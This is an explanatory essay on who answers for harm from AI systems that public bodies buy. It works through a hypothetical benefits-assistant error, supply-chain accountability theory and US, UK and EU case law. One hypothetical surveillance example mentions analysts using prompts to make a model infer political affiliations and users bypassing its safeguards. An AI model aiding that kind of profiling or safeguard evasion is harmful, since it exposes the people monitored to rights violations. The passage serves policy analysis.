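# Who answers for government AI: dividing accountability among developers, vendors and public bodies

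## The parties, and the grounds for holding each to account

Accountability for government AI concerns who must explain, pay for or put right the harm a public body causes with an AI system supplied by a private company. Public bodies use such systems to check benefit claims, look for fraud and sort applications, and they often buy them instead of building them. When such a system harms someone, at least two organisations are involved, and most legal systems apply different rules to governments and companies.

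Government AI usually involves four parties. The developer builds and trains the AI model, the statistical core that turns an input such as a document into an output such as a summary. The vendor sells the public body a working system, and may have trained the model itself or may rent one from a developer and add the parts a customer needs. The deployer is the institution that uses the system on people, usually a public body. The European Union's AI Act makes the deployer a legal role, alongside the "provider", which markets a system under its own name. The fourth party is the person affected by the decision, who usually had no say in how the system was built, bought or used.

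In a hypothetical case, a county benefits office in the United States buys an assistant that processes claimants' documents and recommends whether payments should continue. The vendor built it on a developer's general-purpose model, which is sold for many uses that the developer cannot list in advance. The vendor's software sends queries to that model over the internet. The developer chose the training data, the tests before release and the terms of use. It could see the vendor's queries but knew nothing of the county or its eligibility rules. The vendor chose the model, wrote its standing instructions and tried the result on sample files. It could see its own test results but not how the developer had trained the model. The county chose to buy the assistant, decided which claims to run through it, and gave each caseworker a few minutes to approve or reject a recommendation. It could see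 the claimant's whole file but nothing of the model. One month the assistant counts a claimant's one-off payment of back wages as regular monthly income and recommends ending her payments. The caseworker approves, and the payments stop. The claimant, who had no part in any of these choices, sees only a letter stating that her income was over the limit.

### Accountability, liability and moral responsibility

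In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union's institutions, Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist, can question the actor and judge its answer, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insisted on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only volunteering information. For the same reason, he did not count transparency as accountability. If a county published a description of its AI assistant on its website, that would help a forum examine the assistant, but it would not mean that any forum was doing so. An ombudsman counts as a forum even without the power to punish, because its findings can lead others to act.

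On this definition, the county has several forums: an appeals hearing, its elected board, its auditors and the courts. The vendor's forum is the county, its customer. The developer's forum is the vendor, to the extent that their contract gives the vendor a right to ask questions. The claimant has no forum where she can make the developer explain itself, unless a court lets her sue it.

Liability is one form of accountability, in which the forum is a court and the consequence is a duty to pay for the harm or put it right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often conflate responsibility with liability, and focusing only on who must compensate leaves out much else that matters, including answerability. The claimant might well want to know why her payments stopped, and to keep the office from doing the same to others, whether or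 not anyone owes her money.

Under the usual test of moral responsibility, given in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014), a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. A party can be accountable without being responsible in this sense. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) notes that a society may hold a party accountable for harm it did not directly cause because that party has the money to pay, can give an explanation, or holds a certain position, and gives government buyers of AI systems as an example. So the county may have to answer for the claimant's loss even if all its employees behaved reasonably.

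Blame gets harder to place as more people contribute. Thompson, a political theorist, named this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* he argued that when a great many officials each have some part in what a modern state does, it is difficult to pin moral responsibility on any of them. He rejected two customary ways out, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. His later article explains what goes wrong if one blames only the organisation: either all its members are equally at fault, or all of them get off, whatever each one did. (He has no objection to fining the organisation as well.)

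Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, and Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later updated it for machine learning. She originally described four layers. Companies write software in settings where nobody is responsible for every decision; separate teams write separate modules and borrow others from outside; the finished program depends on other programs; and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning adds to the problem because developers now publish or rent out whole trained models, each already the work of many people before anyone builds on it. The county's assistant has the problem both within each organisation and between them.

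*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a briefing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners. They consistently acknowledged that their systems could do harm, but almost always thought that someone else in the supply chain should deal with it.

The parties can also use statistical error as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection system that tests predict will be 94% accurate. If it performs as promised, its makers can describe every misdiagnosis as expected, and expected errors can seem like nobody's fault. The vendor could make the same argument about the claimant. But an error rate known in advance is also a reason to have a way of catching the errors, and the vendor and the county both chose how much checking there would be.

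### Four grounds, tested on the county case

Arguments about which contributor should answer for a system tend to rest on four grounds: control over its behaviour, knowledge of the risk, benefit from its use, and ability to prevent or repair the harm. Control and knowledge are the opposites of the two excuses Thompson identifies, compulsion and ignorance. On benefit and the ability to act, Cooper and colleagues observe that civil law often considers who could have intervened or who gained when deciding who must answer to whom.

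Which party had control depends on the behaviour at issue. The vendor's software uses the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's program use another's without having a copy of it. Brown notes that only the developer can change the model in that arrangement, which seems to make the misreading of the back wages the developer's responsibility. But the vendor wrote the instructions and could have included one about irregular payments, and the county decided that a recommendation and a caseworker's quick approval were enough to stop someone's income.

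European judges have faced a similar question in data protection law, which puts the main duties on whoever controls the processing of personal data. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) summarises the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which has held that several parties can be controllers in one chain, and that a party can be a controller without access to the data. Each usually answers only for the stages it influences, and using someone else's platform does not remove a party's responsibility. A similar rule would help a claimant, because the county could not avoid responsibility by blaming the vendor. It would help less with a stage that two parties shaped together, such as the misreading, which resulted from the developer's model and the vendor's instructions jointly.

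Accountability divides differently when the ground is knowledge. The developer probably knows best how often its model misreads figures, but it does not know that this county's claimants sometimes receive back wages. The county knows that, and knows what a stopped payment does to a household. The vendor knows a little of both. Thompson would not excuse the developer merely because it had never heard of the claimant. He argues that an executive need not have foreseen a subordinate's particular lapse to be held responsible, because some patterns of fault are common enough that any competent official should expect them. The same reasoning applies to companies. A developer can expect that its model will sometimes misread a payslip and that some customer will act on the result. If only actual knowledge counted, a party could avoid accountability by choosing not to find out, which is a good reason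 to count what it ought to have known.

All three organisations benefit. The developer earns money on queries, the vendor earns money on the sale, and the county saves staff time. Cobbe and colleagues argue that rules which put design duties on parties further down the chain shield developers, who profit from each query. But benefit seems a weak ground for blame. Taxpayers also gain from a cheaper benefits office, as do claimants whose cases move faster, and they have done nothing wrong. Benefit is a better reason for sharing out a cost when nobody was careless. Even then, an outsider who has not read the contracts cannot tell who gained how much, and so cannot work out the shares.

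Only the county can restart the payments, and it could do so the same day, but all three parties could have helped prevent the cut-off. The county could have had someone telephone the claimant first. The vendor could have prevented the same mistake for all its customers with one more instruction and a few more test files. The developer could have made such mistakes rarer in every use of the model, at greater cost and with less certainty. Negligence law has a method for calculating who could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost, but the ranking of these options is not really in doubt.

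Brown applies this ground differently. For a model behind an API, he suggests that a regulator could make the developer primarily responsible for finding and addressing risks, since only the developer can alter the model. He cites *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York decision that required a car maker to test the component parts of its cars, because neither the buyer nor the local dealer could see much of how the cars were made. He also reports the position of a group of European civil-society organisations, which agree that shifting every duty downstream would make systems less safe but argue that deployers should handle human oversight and testing for the particular use. The car case fits the county only in part. Like MacPherson, the county could not inspect how the product was made, but he bore the physical risk himself, whereas the county was risking someone else's income.

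Each organisation therefore has a defence that is true. The developer did not know about the county. The vendor could not alter the model and did not approve the termination. The county had no access to the model, so it could not have found the flaw by studying it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that accountability has to follow what each party does, because some parties in a chain have no meaningful effect on the outcome, the others affect it unequally, and none is responsible for the whole chain.

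Thompson similarly advises describing the harm narrowly. Too many people contribute to an outcome like "the claimant lost her income". "Nobody tested the assistant on irregular wages" can be traced to one or two people, and "caseworkers had a few minutes per file" to the manager who set the limit. He also wants organisations to name in advance the people who must monitor and fix their structure, so that everyone knows whom to ask after the next failure. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately declined to assign individual blame, and Thompson thinks its reforms suffered because, without knowing who had failed to do what, nobody could tell which jobs needed redesigning.

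### How far each party can see

All of this assumes that someone can find out who did what. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those parties deal with, but it often knows nothing beyond that. In the county case, the developer knows who the vendor is, may know about the county, and does not know who the claimant is. The county knows who the vendor is but might have to ask which company's model it is using.

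Naming every party would not solve the problem. Developers do not know the settings in which customers use their models, and customers typically have no access to the model itself and often little information about its training and testing. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge. Cobbe and colleagues think that in many supply chains no party has enough knowledge or control to carry one out reliably, and they therefore doubt that rules built on risk management suit these chains at all. Developers also revise their models, so an assessment the county made in spring may be out of date by autumn. A developer that does not know who might later demand an explanation also does not know which records to keep.

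The evidence from Cobbe and colleagues and from Brown suggests that the horizon is partly a result of companies' choices, not just a fact about the technology. Cobbe and colleagues propose that developers could ask new customers who they are and what they intend, as banks do, though they acknowledge that this would let developers see only a step or two further along the supply chain. Brown points out that an API already allows a developer to prohibit certain uses and monitor actual ones. A developer that could have asked its vendor what the product was for, but did not, has a weaker claim to ignorance than one whose model anyone can download and run in private.

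In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) adapt to language models a 2021 framework, from a time when it was still reasonable to build accountability around the team that made an application. They now arrange the framework around the whole supply chain, with each layer accountable for its own contribution and passing documentation and guarantees to the next. They put more weight on monitoring systems after release, because systems that do well in testing often behave unpredictably in use. They also want end users to answer for what they do with the system, since their prompts shape its outputs.

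In one hypothetical example, an agency acquires a system that searches public communications for security threats. The system reaches the agency through a model provider, a platform and an integrator. The agency gradually starts monitoring the general population, analysts discover prompts that make the model infer people's political affiliations, and some users bypass the safeguards. An audit by any single organisation would miss much of this. If every organisation in the chain had duties, the platform might notice the unusual pattern of use, the model provider might already have documented the weakness, and the integrator might spot the departure from the original purpose.

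That is plausible, but it depends on each layer passing on what it notices to somebody with the power and the motive to act. Percy and d'Avila Garcez expect such arrangements to become fragmented or merely performative without shared information, aligned incentives and institutions that can act on the signals. They also accept that some risks to fundamental rights may need formal regulation.

User accountability is the update that fits the county least well. The user there is the caseworker. Percy and d'Avila Garcez themselves criticise arrangements that make a human responsible without giving that person real power to intervene, and their example is a therapist who must step in whenever one of several chatbots produces a flagged output. A caseworker with a few minutes per file is not much better off. The claimant never uses the system, so she has no place in their core chain of model developers,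 application developers and users.

### Purpose-built systems and general-purpose models

Suppose the county had instead commissioned software designed for one public task, such as flagging likely fraud. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this changes the question of responsibility. The builder trains such a system on past cases whose outcomes are known, then tests it on cases held back from the training. The test has an obvious target and covers the uses the builder intends, and someone else can repeat it. Builder and buyer often work on the system together, so both know the possible harms or could foresee them. The four grounds then mostly apply to the same company, because the one that shaped the system's behaviour also knew its purpose and could have tested for the harm.

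The developer of a general-purpose model trains it to predict missing words across enormous quantities of text, which gives it abilities useful for many tasks that nobody specified. People can then fine-tune the model for a particular use, training it further on a smaller set of examples, without knowing how the developer built it. The developer can test general abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues find that the link between those scores and performance on a specific real-world job is often weak. A developer could therefore get excellent test results without learning how well the model handles back wages in benefits files.

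On liability, Wang and colleagues single out foreseeability, the requirement in most areas of law that a defendant could have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. Many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee, and its complexity makes particular errors hard to predict even when the use is known. They connect this to a general reluctance to hold the makers of general-purpose tools liable. Nobody sues telephone manufacturers, for example, over crimes planned by telephone. They add that once a customer has adapted a model, the developer's part cannot be cleanly separated from the customer's, so courts would have to reconstruct the changes one by one, at considerable expense.

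The telephone comparison has limits. A telephone carries what its users say, and users who plan a crime are misusing it, but the county's assistant produced the mistake itself, from a payslip, while the county was using it for what the vendor had sold it to do. The comparison is also weaker if the developer has been marketing its model to government agencies, because it then knows the general kind of use even if it does not know the county. Wang and colleagues do not think their argument exempts developers. They note that developers are few, keep access to the core of the system, can control what they release, and have a great deal of market power over everyone who builds on their models.

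### Two bodies of law

Different laws also bind the different parties. Constitutional and administrative law binds the state. An American county that wants to end a benefit someone is entitled to owes that person procedural due process, meaning notice and a fair chance to be heard. Administrative law typically adds other duties, such as requiring the county to follow its own published rules. A company does not take on these duties merely by selling software to a government, although American courts sometimes treat a private company's conduct as the state's. British and European law draws a broadly similar line, since judicial review and human-rights claims are mainly available against public authorities. Companies are bound mainly by private law: tort law covers careless harm to others, product law covers defective goods, and contract law protects the people who made the agreement.

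The claimant could lose against the county, the vendor and the developer even though nobody disputes that cutting off her benefits was a mistake. She has a good complaint against the county about a letter that gave her no means of finding the mistake, and she may well get her payments back, but immunity rules may still keep her from collecting damages for the weeks she went without. Her constitutional complaint against the vendor fails unless a court treats the vendor as part of the state. She has no contract with the vendor, and negligence law in many American states offers little to a person whose loss is purely financial. The developer has all the vendor's defences, and she must also persuade a court that the developer should have foreseen a benefits decision.

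## Duties a public body keeps when it buys the system

The county cannot answer the claimant's complaint by blaming the vendor. Someone who takes care in choosing an independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's mistakes. But some duties are non-delegable, which means that whoever owes the duty is still liable if the people hired to do the work do it badly. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a state that contracts out prison medicine still owes its prisoners adequate care. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), after a pupil suffered a severe brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. It held that the education authority had to ensure that whoever taught her took care, and that choosing a competent firm was not enough.

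When an American agency buys software to make decisions about people, the duty at issue is usually procedural due process. It applies only if the state is taking away someone's life, liberty or property, but courts treat a benefit as property if the law entitles a person to it, and a job as property if the employer can end it only for good cause. Once the duty applies, courts decide how much process the state owes.

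American courts answer that with a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court weighs the private interest at stake against the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedure. It also considers how likely the current procedure is to remove the benefit by mistake and how much a better one would reduce that risk. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court held that a later hearing was enough because he could first dispute the decision in writing, the evidence was mostly medical reports, and his benefits did not depend on financial need. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because a person who lives on them may have nothing else. The county's claimant is much closer to the welfare recipients than to Eldridge, since her benefit depends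 on a low income.

Software affects this balance mainly through the risk of error. A caseworker who misunderstands back wages gets some files wrong, but an assistant with the same flaw may get every file that involves them wrong. An agency can measure that risk by checking a sample of files, and can often reduce it for everyone with one cheap safeguard. An agency that has never checked will struggle to argue that a better procedure is not worth the cost.

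### What two benefits agencies could explain

Idaho and Arkansas used software to decide how much home care disabled people could get under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. Both states cut people's care sharply, which led to lawsuits.

Idaho's software set a yearly budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor visited, filled in a form about needs such as help with feeding, and entered the answers into a spreadsheet, which started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one woman it began at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. Eppink (2023), the claimants' lawyer, told a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* that when he asked how the state had calculated sudden cuts, some of more than 30%, its lawyers replied that the method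 was a trade secret. A court order then made the state hand over an ordinary Excel file with the formulas in hidden cells. Department staff had written the formulas, yet each official Eppink's team questioned named a colleague as the person who could explain the cuts, until the referrals led back to someone already named.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's 2016 decision in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, the department started with 3,512 people's records but built the formulas from only the 733 that its software could use. It estimated that the tool would give too little to between 10% and 15% of people, but it never counted how many actually got too little. When staff reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of them. That figure presumably overstates the tool's error rate, because people with bad budgets were the most likely to ask for a review. The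 department had since abolished that review. People who appealed had to prove a threat to their "health and safety", a phrase that no written standard defined, and many had nobody to help them.

The judge held that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process. He gave the department 90 days to file plans to improve the tool and test it regularly, define "health and safety", and find each person a competent representative before confirming a cut. He also awarded the claimants' lawyers about $400,000 in fees. The state had made the tool itself, although lawyers often cite *K.W.* in arguments about bought AI. The only product from a private company was a scoring booklet that the assessors used.

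Arkansas relied much more on outsiders. Until 2016 a nurse decided how many hours of care a person needed, up to 56 a week. The state then adopted a method from interRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers, and hired a vendor to turn it into software. According to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018), the method used about 60 symptoms and conditions to sort people into categories, each with its own number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, she recalls that when she protested, the assessor told her this was what the computer was showing.

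Calo and Citron (2020) report in *The Automated Administrative State* that the software recorded an amputee as having "no foot problems" and so reduced his care. At a federal trial, agency officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. The people who had designed the method and the software could not or would not explain the results either. The Markup (2020) reports that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes, and that nobody noticed the mistake until the claimants' lawyers found it during the litigation.

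The federal case led the state to give people better information about their cuts, while a separate state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, stopped the system on different grounds. Seven recipients argued that the agency had not told the public enough about the method when it adopted the rule authorising it. Their hours had fallen by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of the case. A judge temporarily protected the seven in February 2017, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order that November. In May 2018, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services website, the judge found that the agency's notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. He barred the method across the state until the agency had adopted it properly.

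The court in *Ledgerwood* therefore never decided whether the algorithm was any good. The agency could have kept a poor algorithm by publishing a better notice. The ruling still matters for bought systems because it means an agency has to tell the public what it is buying, in enough detail for people to object, before it uses the system to decide anything. In Arkansas, disabled people and their carers might then have pointed out the amputee problem.

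The order was also slow to reach most people facing cuts, and for fifteen months it protected only seven of them. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who brought both cases, estimates in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts.

### When the vendor keeps its method secret

From 2011 to 2015 Houston's school district rated teachers partly with software from SAS, which compared the progress of each teacher's pupils in state tests with the Texas average. SAS did not want to explain the scores, and the district did not want an explanation either. Scores fell into five categories, and a teacher just below the lowest threshold could lose her job even though there was no meaningful difference between her and a colleague just above it. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

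The teachers' union sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), found that the district could explain very little about the scores. SAS kept its code and method from both the district and the teachers. The district had never audited a score or paid anyone else to do so. It accepted that mistakes could happen, but told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score. The union's expert had far more access than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores.

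The district argued that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Judge Stephen Smith agreed, but he said the district still could not violate teachers' rights. If an agency bases serious decisions on a secret algorithm that leaves people no fair way to contest them, he wrote, a court should "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". He relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the laboratory no longer had them.

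The victory was limited. Smith did not order the district to do anything. He ruled that the due process claim could go to trial but rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too poor a measure to be rational. He wrote that governments may use "blunt tools". The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify. The opinion is one trial judge's view, and it helps only people who have something that counts as property. A federal court in Tennessee had held that teachers' bonuses, which another SAS product helped to decide, did not count.

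A year before the Houston ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court was more lenient in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after police linked him to a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned his score on COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, would not reveal how it weighted his answers to a questionnaire. The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check those answers and the public records used in his score, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that a score must never decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports giving judges a score must carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret and that some studies had raised concerns about how such tools classify minority offenders. Justice Shirley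 Abrahamson added that the court had repeatedly asked lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

These warnings require nothing of the vendor and don't help the sentencing judge tell whether a particular score is wrong. They rest on the assumption that the score is only one factor among several. Houston's school district made the same argument about its teachers, but Smith did not believe it, because the district had set targets for removing people with low scores. The two rulings can be reconciled mainly because the judges differed on how much the score mattered in practice. The county's claimant might win under either ruling, because her letter gave no figure she could compare with her payslips, whereas Loomis at least knew what information had gone into his score.

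Judges can also make the state disclose confidential material to the people who need it. In Idaho, the company that published the scoring booklet objected that copying would cost it sales and help people prepare for the test. The judge weighed that harm under *Mathews* against the risk of mistakes. Assessors copied scores by hand across several pages, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. He held that people must be able to use the relevant pages in their appeals, and suggested a protective order to limit who else could see them.

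The state then chose another assessment with a secret manual, the Supports Intensity Scale, and supported its publisher in keeping the manual from the claimants. Eppink points out that the publisher sold the manual on its website for $130. While a ruling was pending, the publisher told the state that it would withdraw the product from Idaho rather than let people on Medicaid see it. The court ruled against the secrecy in 2023. The Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports that the state could either give people the information or find an assessment that withheld nothing. The state asked the judge to reconsider, and he declined, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

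European law can directly require the company that produced a score to explain it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between an Austrian consumer and the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused the consumer a €10-a-month contract after the firm's automated check gave a poor result. EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The Court held that the firm had to explain the procedure it had actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it had used and how. Sending a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

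The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot exclude every explanation that would reveal a trade secret. The case involved no public body, but the same regulation covers most of what public authorities do outside policing. The Court's procedure has an advantage over the Houston ruling because a neutral official can read the secret and pass on only what the person needs. In Houston, the choice was between keeping the method secret and giving up the system.

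All of these disputes concern systems with a formula that somebody could disclose. The county's assistant runs on a general-purpose model, and a developer could publish every number in that model without helping the claimant understand why it had misread her payslip. To appeal, she only needs the letter to show which document the assistant used, what monthly income it took from it and what the limit was, so that she can find the mistake herself. A federal appeals court had already required Idaho to give people enough detail to prepare a response, and the county could meet that standard by keeping a record of the figures the assistant extracts. Secrecy is a greater obstacle when a system produces a judgement, such as a teacher's effectiveness or the risk that someone will reoffend, because the person has nothing of their own to check it against.

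### Checking the system before anyone complains

Due process mostly protects people after an agency has decided against them, or is about to. English law goes further on discrimination, because the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to consider, as they act, whether they need to do something to prevent it. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to a facial recognition system the force had bought from the Japanese company NEC. The force used it to scan crowds and compare faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued after the force scanned him twice, once in the city centre and once at a protest.

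The judges found that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through someone independent, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. NEC would not disclose the data on which it had trained the software, for commercial reasons. The judges thought that this might be understandable, but that it did not help the force with a duty that they described as its own and non-delegable. They did not find that the software was biased. The force broke the law by not looking. (It also lost because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and because it had assessed the effects on privacy badly.)

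The software could be tested without NEC's training data. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested a later version for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police, using volunteers and a large set of photographs. At the setting the forces used, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between ethnic groups or between men and women. At more permissive settings, the software wrongly matched Black people more often.

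An American county probably has no equally broad duty to look for bias in advance, although the *K.W.* order to regularly test the budget tool comes close to a duty to look for errors. The same kind of test would suit the county, which could run a few hundred old files through the assistant, including some with irregular wages, and compare the recommendations with decisions it knows to be right. It would not need the developer's permission or secrets. Wang and colleagues are right that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot test for every use, but a deployer has the easier task of testing only its own.

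### Should the deployer answer alone?

The courts in Idaho and Houston treated an agency's failure to understand its system as a reason to rule against it. State governments have generally argued the opposite in court, a position that Crawford and Schultz, in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019), sum up as "we cannot be responsible for something we don't understand". One could go further than the courts and argue that only the deployer should answer to the people it harms, and that it can settle with its suppliers afterwards.

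That would make things much simpler for a claimant. She already knows who stopped her payments, because the county's name is on the letter. She has to show that the county gave her inadequate notice or no fair hearing, and she does not have to work out whether the mistake began with the developer's training or the vendor's instructions. In Arkansas the errors could have come from interRAI's method, from the vendor's code or from the agency's choices, and the claimants won without having to prove which. (In Michigan, people whom an automated fraud system had wrongly accused did sue the vendors, and had to take on that question.)

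A sole defendant should also have a strong reason to buy carefully, and there is some evidence that this happens. Houston's school district ended its contract with SAS in 2016, during the teachers' case, and British police eventually had the software tested. But Idaho lost in court over a secret booklet and then picked another assessment with a secret manual. In Arkansas, the legislature told the agency to drop the algorithm, and its simpler replacement found 30% of people on the programme entirely ineligible. De Liban writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that many lost their care before they could appeal, and that his office had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. He is not a neutral source, but in 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 over in-home care that it had improperly cut or ended, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to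 settle case over in-home care* (2023).

These incentives may be weak because taxpayers pay for a loss in court, years after the contract is signed. Eppink's team needed more than 2,000 hours of legal work and over $40,000 of expert help to win, so an official choosing software can reasonably expect most claimants won't get that far.

A second difficulty is that courts usually order the agency to stop, or declare that it broke the law, and someone then has to provide a system that works. In *K.W.* the judge could order the department to repair the tool because its own staff had written it. The Houston district could not have repaired SAS's software, and it would have had to pay SAS even to correct one score. Arkansas could not go back to its old method. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal Medicaid official told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate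 attendant care hours" because the federal government had approved the programme on the basis of an assessment tool. The agency brought its algorithm back through an emergency rule, and the trial judge held it in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt order, over the dissent of the chief justice, who thought the agency had evaded the original ruling.

Idaho still had no replacement tool years after losing in court. It planned to introduce a new budget tool in June 2022 but postponed it after the claimants' lawyers raised new objections, according to a March 2026 record from the Idaho Legislature. In November 2024, the Idaho district court appointed a special master, an outsider who helps a court carry out its orders. According to a 2025 ruling, she and the parties were still trying to choose a tool. The claimants wanted the department held in contempt for "dragging its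 feet", while the department blamed unforeseen problems. The delay has also affected care providers. Some legislators told News From The States that providers' raises in 2022 had been partly meant for the new tool, which never came, and a bill proposed to cut $21.8 million from those providers' rates. None of this shows that the court was wrong to intervene, since its first injunction restored the claimants' budgets to their level before the cuts, which was what they most needed. But the county's claimant might reasonably also want the assistant to stop misreading payslips, and an order against the county cannot change the developer's model.

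A vendor can still sell the same product elsewhere when an agency loses in court. No supplier was a defendant in the Idaho, Arkansas or Houston cases, and the rulings bound only the agencies that lost. Calo and Citron note that agencies in nearly half the American states used interRAI's methods, and that New York was still using the Arkansas method in 2020. Some of the problems in Arkansas came from how that state's vendor had coded the method, so New Yorkers did not necessarily suffer the same errors, but the Arkansas orders did not require anyone to check. According to the ACLU of Idaho, the Supports Intensity Scale was in use in 20 states and the District of Columbia when the judge in the Idaho case ruled against its secrecy. Its publisher had been willing to lose Idaho as a customer rather than disclose the manual.

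If all its customers had faced the same order, the publisher would probably have opened the manual rather than lose them all. Holding only the deployer accountable could therefore change vendors' behavior through the market, but many agencies would have to make the same demand at about the same time, and lawsuits reach them one by one. General-purpose models make this harder. A single county is a tiny customer of the vendor and not a customer of the developer at all, so it has little power to demand changes from either, even if its contract lets it audit the vendor. Crawford and Schultz propose that courts treat vendors as part of the state, which would let claimants bring constitutional claims against them directly.

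There is a strong case that the public body that deploys a system should always answer to the claimant, because she can identify it and it can restore her payments. The argument for holding it solely accountable depends on whether it can pass the pressure on to its suppliers, which Idaho could not do even with a federal judge on the claimants' side.

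## Who makes the decision when a private system produces it

When the claimant complains, the county can reply that a caseworker approved the recommendation. The vendor can point to the same approval to argue that it only gave advice. Both replies assume that the caseworker made the decision. But the caseworker had a few minutes for the file and could not see how the assistant had arrived at the income figure, so the claimant may well think that the assistant made the decision.

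Under the private non-delegation doctrine in American constitutional law, government may take advice from a private party, but it may not give final decision-making power to one that no official supervises.

### How much control officials must keep

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Court objected that these producers were private businesses whose interests often conflicted with those of the competitors they would bind. Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them. The Court upheld that law in 1940 because the boards worked under the agency's authority.

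In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Supreme Court had to decide whether Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was private or part of the government. Congress had told Amtrak to write performance standards jointly with a federal regulator. Freight companies own most of the track that Amtrak uses, and the standards could expose them to penalties for delaying its trains. An appeals court struck down the scheme because the statute that governs Amtrak describes it as a private company. The Supreme Court looked instead at who controlled Amtrak. The government owned most of its stock, chose almost all of its board and set its goals, so the Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose. The appeals court then struck down the scheme again, holding that due process does not allow even a government body to regulate its competitors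 when it has a commercial stake.

The Supreme Court's fullest recent discussion of the test is in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a federal fund that subsidises service for poor and rural households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter, using estimates from a private non-profit company. An advocacy group argued that the company was really setting the rate. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and writes the rules that determine which costs it counts. The FCC receives the estimates, with supporting documents, at least 60 days before the quarter starts and can change them. Anyone who objects to the company's actions can ask the FCC to consider them afresh.

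The group also complained that the FCC was rubber-stamping the company's figures. The Supreme Court replied that the number of changes was irrelevant because the figures could not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". A high approval rate might mean that officials were not paying attention, that they had sorted out disagreements beforehand, or that the task left little to disagree about. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, wrote separately that she doubted private non-delegation is a constitutional principle in its own right, according to a case summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group.

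On that reasoning the county would probably win, because the caseworker can reject any recommendation and none takes effect without approval. The claimant's lawyer could answer that the FCC had the company's documents, two months to read them and a narrow accounting task to supervise, while the caseworker had only a recommendation and a queue of cases. That distinction is fair, but the Court's language about say-so does not depend on it.

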